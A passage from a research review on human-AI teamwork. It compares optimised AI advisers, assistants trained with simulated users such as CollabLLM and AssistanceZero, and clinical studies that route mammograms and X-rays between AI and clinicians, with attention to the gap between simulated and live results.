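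The table compares each optimised adviser with ordinary advice on the same task. All gains are in percentage points of accuracy, and the intervals are the rough estimates given above.

| Optimised adviser | Simulated gain | Live gain | Live participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained for low-confidence photographs | +0.8 (Amin and colleagues) | +7, interval 3 to 11 (Mahmood and colleagues) | 130 crowdworkers |
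| Exaggerated confidence (Vodrahalli and colleagues) | +1.9 to +3.1 | +5.2, interval 1 to 9 | 100 crowdworkers |
| Faces for loan decisions (Hilgard and colleagues) | Not simulated | About −1 | Crowdworkers |
| Model for doctors with extra information (Hilgard and colleagues) | 0 to +33 | Not tested | None |
| Pair of specialist models (Amin and colleagues) | +6.0 | Not tested | None |
| TeamRules on FICO loans (Wolczynski and colleagues) | −1.1 to +19.2 | Not tested | None |

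In the two rows with both simulated and live results, the live gain was larger. Deferral showed the opposite pattern, as gains on synthetic data mostly disappeared with real human labels. But two comparisons are weak evidence that simulations underestimate the benefit of optimised advice. The photograph studies used different models, and the interval around the live gain from exaggerated confidence includes the simulated gain. Researchers may also be more likely to publish a live test that worked. The advisers with the largest simulated gains in the table have not been tested live.

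None of the live studies tested professionals on decisions from their own jobs. Apart from the 12 computer science students, the participants were crowdworkers or other people doing unfamiliar tasks or playing games. Cost is one reason. The prediction-set study cost £7,150 without specialists, and Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez note that a study of the same size with doctors would be expensive.

Professionals may respond to a team-trained adviser differently than crowdworkers do. Hilgard and colleagues point out that professionals tend to use their own judgment and depart from a machine's advice, while crowdworkers are likely to follow it. A radiologist might easily ignore a team-trained model's mistakes on scans she finds simple. But those mistakes might also convince her that the model is unreliable and lead her to ignore it on the difficult scans it was trained to help with.

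## Have assistants trained with simulated users helped real users?

Developers have also applied team training to longer tasks, such as writing an essay with an AI assistant. They usually train chat assistants by rewarding each reply separately. In the newer approach, they reward the assistant for the result of the whole joint task, often taking into account how much effort the person put in. The assistant needs a very large number of practice conversations, which would be slow and expensive with real people, so a program plays the user.

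Most assistants trained with simulated users have done better than their untrained versions in tests with real people. In the most controlled experiment, though, the benefit depended on how the researchers built the simulated user. A simulated user has to react to whatever the assistant does, while a simulated expert for a classifier only has to give an answer.

### How CollabLLM scores a reply

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, trained an assistant to take account of how each reply affects the rest of the conversation. If a user asks for an article about optimism, an immediate draft looks more helpful than a question about tone, but the question may save several rounds of revision. Their method works as follows:

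1. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, plays the user. It has a goal that the assistant can't see, such as a particular finished article.
2. After each candidate reply, the simulated user and the assistant continue the conversation for a few turns.
3. The method scores the resulting conversation as task result − length penalty + engagement rating. The task result might be how closely the document matches the target article, or whether a program passes its tests. The penalty rises with the amount of text, up to a maximum of 1, and another language model rates engagement from 0 to 1.
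4. The candidate reply's score is the average over the simulated continuations. Training makes high-scoring replies more likely.

In one example, the user wanted a function that splits a text file into words. One reply gave complete but incorrect code, and another asked a question first. A reward for immediate helpfulness scored the code higher. A reward for the immediate task result gave both replies zero, since neither contained a correct program. After two or three more simulated turns, the reply that asked a question scored much higher.

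Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, and compared it with the original model and with the original prompted to ask questions. These are the results with simulated users for the trained version behind their headline figures:

| Measure | Original | Prompted to ask | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents, similarity to target (BLEU) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Programs that pass their tests | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
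| Maths problems solved | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |
| Engagement on documents, out of 100 | 46 | 62 | 92 |

The paper's headline gain of 18.5% in task performance is relative. In absolute terms, the gains over the prompted model are 1.8 to 4 points, and 4 points on the 200 maths problems equals eight problems. Engagement improved far more, but the training rewarded it directly.

### CollabLLM with real users

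In the live study, 201 Mechanical Turk workers each wrote a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement with one of the three assistants, assigned at random. They exchanged at least eight turns with the assistant and rated the document and the interaction from 1 to 10.

About 57% of CollabLLM's users rated their document "very good", compared with 39% of the original model's users. That 17.6-point gap matches the 17.6% rise in satisfaction the paper reports. The published percentages are consistent with groups of 58 and 61 people, so the 95% confidence interval for the gap would run from about 0 to 35 points. CollabLLM's users also spent 10.4% less time than the original model's users and 15.6% less than the prompted model's users.

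Based on those two time savings, people took about 6% longer with the prompted model than with the original. In the simulated document task, the prompted model had seemed more efficient because it generated 12% less text. Wu and colleagues attribute the lost time to unnecessary questions, and one participant complained that the model "asked me the same questions over and over".

The live study didn't test an assistant given the same amount of training but rewarded for single replies, so some of CollabLLM's advantage over the original could come from extra training on writing tasks rather than from the reward for the whole conversation. Wu and colleagues made the fairer comparison only in simulation, where rewards that looked ahead in the conversation worked better than rewards for the immediate reply.

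### Building houses in Minecraft

In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant that helps a player build a house in the video game Minecraft. Only the player can see the blueprint, so the assistant must infer it from the player's actions. Both gain 1 point when either places or removes a block correctly and lose 1 point when either does so incorrectly. The assistant's network predicts the finished house and the player's next action, and a search program uses those predictions to plan.

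The researchers compared eight simulated players. Those trained only to earn reward built much too fast, finishing at least 79% of a house in three minutes, compared with 25% for real people. Those trained only to imitate recordings of people were too slow. The player that best matched real people combined imitation with planning and finished 26% in three minutes, although the recordings covered just 18 building sessions by five people.

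With that simulated player, the assistant cut the number of blocks the player had to place or remove by 27%, from 245 to 179, and the pair finished slightly more of the house. An assistant trained to imitate a human helper saved the player only about four actions.

Sixteen real people then did a practice round and built the same house four times, in varying order: alone, with each of the two assistants, and with an expert human helper. They needed significantly fewer actions with the team-trained assistant than alone (p < 0.05, one-sided). They rated the team-trained assistant's helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for the human expert.

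The two assistants ranked in the same order with real players as with simulated ones. But the imitation-trained assistant was a weak baseline, because its examples of human help came from only about nine sessions. More examples might have narrowed the gap between the two assistants.

### Separating the team reward from extra training

In *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained versions of the same model in the same way but with different rewards. The model was given a vague request and had to find the parts of a program that needed changing. One version was rewarded only for the task. The team-trained version also gained or lost reward depending on how easy its questions were to answer and whether it followed the simulated user's preferences, such as when to ask.

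| Model | Task score | Low effort for the user | Preferences followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (Seed-OSS-36B) | 38.6 | 43.7 | 69.1 |
| Trained for the task only | 56.8 | 42.5 | 57.4 |
| Team-trained | 56.3 | 75.6 | 89.3 |
| GPT-5, no extra training | 55.8 | 36.6 | 13.0 |

The team reward did not raise the task score, but it made the assistant much easier to work with, at least for the simulated users. GPT-5 scored low in the last two columns, which suggests that a more capable model isn't automatically easier to work with. Sun and colleagues also report that the trained agent improved real users' satisfaction on coding tasks.

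In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) trained an assistant to ask users about the image they want before generating it. They removed details from a full description and rewarded the assistant for recovering them from a simulated user, who answered only what it asked. In a preregistered study with 76 people and 456 sessions, the trained assistant helped people match a reference image significantly better, with fewer questions and in less time.

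### What happens when only the simulated user changes?

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained copies of one small assistant, changing only the simulated user. One simulated user was a language model told to play a person. Another was the same model fine-tuned on messages that real people had sent to ChatGPT.

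They tested the assistants on simulated users, recorded conversations and 283 real people. The recorded conversations came from WildBench, a benchmark in which the assistant writes the next reply and AI judges score it against a checklist. The real people worked on a piece of writing and, at every turn, chose the reply they preferred from two assistants.

| Simulated user in training | Score with role-playing user | Score with fine-tuned user | Wins over original, recorded conversations | Wins over original, real people |
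|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original) | 68.5 | 60.9 | | |
| Role-playing | 88.5 | 72.9 | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| Fine-tuned on real messages | 88.7 | 82.5 | 68.4% | 58.1% |

The assistant trained with the role-playing user gained 20 points when tested with that simulated user, but real people liked it no more than the original (95% interval 46.5% to 54.9%). The role-playing user rated the two trained assistants almost equally, while real people preferred the one trained with the fine-tuned user 57.3% of the time.

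More realistic role-playing instructions helped on the recorded conversations but didn't close the gap with the fine-tuned user. A larger language model improved the fine-tuned user but not the role-playing one. The fine-tuned user's advantage was largest in creative writing and disappeared in maths and coding, where a good reply depends more on solving the problem than on understanding the person.

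CollabLLM also used a role-playing model as its simulated user, but it got better results with real users. Wu and colleagues told that model to copy the style of earlier user messages and to show typical user behaviour. They also started from a larger assistant, penalised long conversations and asked for ratings instead of choices between replies. No experiment has tested these differences separately, so it isn't clear which matter.

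### How simulated users differ from people

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play customers on τ-bench, a test in which an AI agent handles flight bookings and shop orders. The researchers gave the same 165 tasks to 31 simulated customers. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers, most of which were easier to serve. When GPT-4o played the customer, for example, 49% of its messages were polite, compared with 15% of people's, and only 1% were short, compared with 29%. Simulated customers also tended to give more information at once and complain less.

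Four models built to imitate people erred in the other direction, succeeding less often than real customers. Zhou and colleagues think this was because the models were bad at following the task instructions. When the researchers told another simulator how people behave, some of its behavior became more human, but it resembled people less overall.

A simulation can also match some groups of people better than others. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) ran 18 of the shop tasks with people in four countries. Among Americans, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulation also predicted results less accurately for speakers of African American Vernacular English.

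They also found that simulation overstated the difficulty of the hardest tasks. Tasks that failed in all five simulated runs succeeded 30.8% of the time with American users. Part of this gap is probably chance, since the researchers sorted the tasks by those same five runs, and tasks that failed partly through bad luck would tend to do better in any new test.

### Do assistants keep their rank with real people?

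An inflated score matters less if it is inflated equally for every assistant, because the best assistant still ranks first. Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) checked this in *SimulatorArena* with 909 conversations between people and nine assistants. They grouped the conversations by assistant and type of task, then compared people's average ratings with those from simulations. The rank correlation was 0.61 for maths tutoring and 0.55 for writing. It rose to 0.77 and 0.70 when the simulated users had detailed profiles of real users. But they extracted those profiles from the same conversations they were trying to predict, and a developer testing a new assistant would have to rely on profiles from older conversations.

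Agreement between simulators can also give false confidence. In *EIBench* (2026), a test of how well models handle emotional conversations, two simulators' rankings of the models correlated at 0.93 with each other but only 0.82 and 0.70 with people's ranking. Some models moved several places when people judged them.

Simulated users can be less reliable at ranking systems that are close in quality. *AutoSim* (2026) ranked 12 search systems with a simulated user and put about 83% of pairs in the same order as the US standards agency NIST. Among the six systems closest in quality, agreement fell to about 67% on the 2023 data, where guessing would give 50%, though it was much higher on the 2024 data. A team-trained assistant is also likely to be close in quality to the same assistant without that training.

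A simulated user can seem human and still be a poor judge of the systems it tests. Zerhoudi (2026) found in *SimEval-IR* almost no correlation (0.09) between how well simulated search sessions passed for real ones and how accurately the simulators ranked search systems. It is safer to check a simulator against results from real people, as Suh and colleagues did.

### Where the comparison with classifiers breaks down

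As with classifiers, gains were largest with the partner used in training and smaller with people. The results from Suh and colleagues show the same pattern across simulation, recorded data and live use, although the three tests used different tasks and measures.

But recorded data are much less useful for conversations. A radiologist's recorded diagnosis can be used as her decision no matter which model defers the scan to her, but the user's later messages in a recorded conversation no longer apply once a new assistant replies differently. WildBench avoids this problem by testing only the next reply, so it can't show whether asking the user a question helps three turns later.

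Open-ended tasks also have no equivalent of the error overlap between human and model. Two people can want different blog posts from the same request, so researchers can't calculate the most a better assistant could add. This makes it harder to tell whether a small gain reflects poor training or a task with little room for improvement.

Many of these studies use satisfaction as an outcome instead, and it varies widely between people. In the study by Dou and colleagues, when two people wrote about the same topic with the same assistant, their ratings of the interaction differed by more than one point out of ten 42% of the time. Satisfaction can also rise without any improvement in the work. In a 15-person study in *CollabBench* (2026), people finished household tasks in fewer steps with either of two trained assistants than with the original model. The assistant that was also rewarded for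 its emotional tone during training got much higher ratings for trust and empathy, but it was no more efficient than the other.

Automatic scoring also has problems. On τ-bench, the automatic check marked some conversations as failures, but customers judged 71% of those to be successes. Some customers may have missed a mistake in their order, and the check may have rejected some acceptable solutions. The Minecraft and image studies avoided much of this uncertainty by giving people a visible target to match, which someone writing a personal statement doesn't have.

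## What do clinical data show about routing cases between AI and clinicians?

Hospitals and screening programmes hold large archives of decisions professionals made on the job. The studies of advisers and chat assistants lacked comparable data because they relied mostly on crowdworkers. Researchers have used the archives to test how AI and clinicians could divide the work of reading eye photographs, mammograms and chest X-rays.

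In the main clinical studies, developers trained the AI for accuracy, and researchers then added a routing rule or showed clinicians its output, so the gains come from routing or advice, not from retraining. There is much less medical evidence on retraining the AI for teamwork. It comes mainly from the tissue slides used by Wilder and colleagues, where joint training barely helped the largest network, and from the chest X-ray benchmark, where team-trained models and confidence rules scored within a point of each other.

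### Dividing eye photographs by predicted error

The diabetic retinopathy study by Raghu and colleagues divided photographs by predicted error and used grades that doctors had already given. One small network predicted where doctors would disagree with each other, and another predicted where the diagnostic network would disagree with the doctors.

Doctors were more likely than the network to be right on only about 5% of the photographs, which helps explain why routing improved on the network by only half a percentage point. The half-point figure also slightly overstates the gain, because it comes from the split between doctors and network that worked best on the evaluation photographs. A simpler rule based only on the network's uncertainty also beat both the doctors and the network, but by less.

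The researchers report only total errors and a combined score, so we can't tell whether routing mainly prevented missed disease or unnecessary referrals. They found that the network made no errors on the 44% of photographs that the rule rated safest to automate. The error-free share was smaller on a second set of photographs, which had less reliable labels.

### Sending uncertain mammograms to a radiologist

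In the German breast screening programme, two radiologists read each mammogram, and a conference settles disagreements. In *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022) simulated replacing some of one radiologist's readings with an AI's decisions. The AI scores each exam from 0 to 1 and uses a confidence threshold with a separate cutoff for each answer. It clears exams below the low cutoff, flags exams above the high cutoff, and passes the rest to the radiologist without showing the score.

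The researchers set the cutoffs on validation data. They then tested the system on 2,793 cancers and 80,058 normal exams from two screening sites that had supplied no training data, weighting the results to match the usual mix of exams.

| Who decides | Cancers missed | False alarms among healthy women | Exams the AI correctly clears |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 12.8% | 6.6% | None |
| AI alone | 15.4% | 8.7% | 91.3% |
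| Referral, main setting | 10.2% | 5.7% | 63.0% |
| Referral, fewest missed cancers | 6.7% | 9.0% | 44.5% |
| Referral, fewest false alarms | 13.2% | 4.1% | 73.8% |

The AI alone missed more cancers and raised more false alarms than the radiologist. The main referral setting produced fewer of both errors than the radiologist, including about a fifth fewer missed cancers, because the AI decided only the exams it was most confident about and left the rest to the radiologist.

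The comparison, though, is with one radiologist rather than the full programme of two readers and a conference. The data also include only cancers that the programme found. Leaving out cancers that both readers missed inflates the radiologists' measured performance and means that any the AI would have caught aren't counted. The bias resembles consensus leakage, since a radiologist's own reading could help get a cancer into the dataset.

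Another assumption is that nobody overrules the AI's confident decisions. In the proposed product, however, radiologists would see a prefilled normal report or a warning and could reject either. Vara, a company that employed several of the researchers, funded the study.

A study led by Sarah Verboom also used the AI's uncertainty to route mammograms. Allegretto reports in *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening* that this cut radiologists' workload by 38% without changing cancer detection or the number of women called back. But radiologists also made more mistakes on the exams the AI was unsure about, which limits how much deferring these exams to them can improve accuracy.

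### Learning a deferral rule for a locked model

Hospitals often can't retrain a diagnostic model, because regulators or the manufacturer require them to use it unchanged. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, designed a system called CoDoC for this situation. It learns a deferral rule from the locked model's scores:

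1. Each past case supplies the model's score, the clinicians' decision and the correct answer.
2. CoDoC estimates how often the model and the clinicians are right at each score, separately for patients with and without the disease. It smooths these estimates across similar scores, so that a few unusual cases don't determine the rule.
3. The developer chooses how to weigh missed disease against false alarms.
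4. CoDoC defers at the scores where clinicians have the advantage under that weighting.

This is a form of confidence comparison, but the rule uses only the score. It routes two mammograms with the same score the same way, even if a radiologist would find one much easier to read.

The researchers replayed past readings from breast screening in Britain and the United States and from tuberculosis screening in Bangladesh. Each cell below gives the percentage of disease cases missed, then the percentage of people without the disease who got a false alarm. Where they tested several settings, the table shows the one aimed at reducing false alarms.

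| Test | Clinicians alone | AI alone | With CoDoC |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK mammograms, one reader | 37.3 / 7.2 | 35.1 / 6.1 | 35.6 / 3.5 |
| UK mammograms, double reading | 32.4 / 3.9 | 35.1 / 6.1 | 31.7 / 3.1 |
| US mammograms, first dataset | 50.0 / 12.0 | 51.7 / 13.7 | 50.0 / 8.8 |
| US mammograms, second dataset | 3.3 / 15.5 | 13.3 / 30.0 | 3.3 / 9.1 |
| Tuberculosis, third company's AI | 10.6 / 37.6 | 10.3 / 37.3 | 10.8 / 32.3 |
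| Tuberculosis, fifth company's AI | 10.6 / 37.6 | 7.2 / 30.9 | 8.2 / 28.3 |

The miss rates aren't comparable between datasets. The UK test counted any cancer that a biopsy confirmed within 39 months, including some that may not have been visible on the mammogram. The second US dataset counted only cancers confirmed within 120 days. Its test set had about 30 of them, so each missed cancer raises the miss rate by more than 3 percentage points.

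CoDoC's strongest result comes from a comparison with British double reading, covering 25,856 women and 414 cancers. CoDoC reduced false alarms without missing more cancers and cut the average number of human readings per exam from 2.1 to 0.7. The reduction in false alarms is 25% according to the paper's summary, but about 21% based on the rates in the table.

When there were plenty of past cases for tuning, as in the UK and tuberculosis tests, CoDoC's learned rule performed almost identically to tuned cutoffs like those Leibig and colleagues used. This fits the earlier finding that a well-tuned confidence threshold is hard to improve on. CoDoC did better on the second US dataset, where there were few cases for tuning.

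The tuberculosis data covered 23,954 people, about half of whom formed the test set. Five commercial AI systems scored their X-rays, and a genetic test supplied the correct answers. CoDoC reduced false alarms by 1.7 to 5.0 points for three systems without a meaningful rise in missed disease. With the two most accurate systems, it mostly reduced one kind of error while increasing the other. To test whether a better rule could help, Dvijotham and colleagues fitted a very flexible one directly to the test data. Even so, the rule barely improved on either system, which suggests that almost nothing more could be gained from these scores. A rule that also used the X-ray image might do better.

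### How radiologists used AI predictions

The replays assume that clinicians either accept the AI's decisions or never see them, so they don't measure how clinicians respond to AI. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, measured that response in an experiment with 227 professional radiologists and 324 past chest X-ray cases. The radiologists saw the AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. Five specialists who weren't participants supplied the main answer key.

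The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions didn't improve their accuracy on average. The predictions did influence them, reducing the average gap between their estimates and the AI's by 18%. This improved accuracy when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and reduced it when the AI was uncertain. Clinical history, which the AI didn't have, reduced the radiologists' average deviation from the reference answers by 4%.

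Agarwal and colleagues explain the result by two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI too little weight, and they treated its prediction as independent evidence even though it came from the same X-ray. The model that best fits their behaviour is

log-odds of final estimate = 0.88 × log-odds of own estimate + 0.26 × (log-odds of AI prediction − log-odds of base rate)

The log-odds of a probability p is log[p/(1 − p)], and the base rate is how common the condition is. Suppose 10% of patients have the condition, the radiologist's own estimate is 30%, and the AI's is 40%. The formula gives a final estimate of 43%, higher than either, because the radiologist has counted the same shadow on the X-ray twice. If the AI's estimate is well below the base rate, the formula usually moves the radiologist's estimate in the right direction, but not far enough.

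### Splitting cases in place of giving advice

Agarwal and colleagues used these results to calculate who should decide each case. When the AI was confident that a condition was absent, it did better alone than radiologists who saw its prediction. When the AI was uncertain, radiologists did better than the AI, and best without seeing its prediction. The researchers conclude that most cases should go to either the AI or an unaided radiologist, and few to a radiologist with AI advice.

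The best way to split cases between AI and radiologists depends on the cost of a missed finding. For airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lung, the AI should decide almost every case if a miss costs less than $100. If a miss is costly enough, radiologists should take part in 51% of cases, mostly without AI advice. The split that minimised diagnostic losses did better than unaided radiologists and saved about $4.90 worth of radiologists' time per case.

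This is good evidence against giving radiologists this kind of advice on every case, but nobody tested the split in practice. The calculation assumes that radiologists would read deferred cases as they did in the experiment, and the researchers acknowledge that a routing system could change how difficult people expect cases to be. The conclusion also depends on radiologists continuing to make the two mistakes. If training taught them to combine the evidence correctly, many more cases should go to a radiologist with AI advice.

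### The Swedish screening trial

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *The Lancet*, January 2026) reports the strongest live evidence, from a randomised trial in Sweden. Normally, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, according to Lund University, the AI gave each exam a risk score, and a second radiologist read only the higher-risk exams. The AI also marked suspicious areas on the images.

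The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to the two groups. The medical reference service epocrates reports the main accuracy results, and HealthDay (2026) reports the rates of interval cancer, which is cancer diagnosed between screening rounds.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Cancers not detected at screening | 19.5% | 26.2% |
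| False alarms among women without cancer | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The detection rate rose mostly because screening found more cancers, not because interval cancers fell sharply. With about 53,000 women in each group, the rates work out to about 340 cancers found at screening with AI and 260 without, and roughly 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. The difference in interval cancers could easily be due to chance. Finding more cancers early could help many women, but some of the extra cancers might never have caused symptoms.

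AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* reports that the AI reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44%. This implies that about 88% of mammograms went to a single radiologist, if we count only first and second readings.

The trial tested triage and decision support together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Skipping second readings explains the lower workload, but the extra detections could have come from the marks on the images, the risk scores or both. The trial also differs from the deferral systems in the replays because a radiologist still read every mammogram, and the risk score determined only how much human effort an exam received. It did not test a team-utility loss because it compared AI-supported reading with double reading, not with a second AI trained differently.

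### What a clinical test of retraining would need

None of these clinical studies compares a model trained for team performance with one trained for accuracy. Dvijotham and colleagues suggest that training the diagnostic model together with the deferral rule might bring further gains, but leave this to future work. In an interview for *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings* (Krass, 2025), Moehring proposes training AI to focus on information the human isn't already using. That could reduce the double counting he and his colleagues found, but their experiment didn't test it.

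A live trial of retraining might have to be very large. The Swedish trial needed about 106,000 women for a 6.7-point difference in cancer detection to reach statistical significance (p = 0.031). If retraining improved detection by 1 point, a trial with the same design would need nearly 4 million women.

Researchers could run a much cheaper first test on archived readings. The German archive has radiologists' decisions on every exam, including those the AI would have decided alone. Researchers could train one model for accuracy and another for team performance, then compare them on the same mammograms with the same number of human readings.
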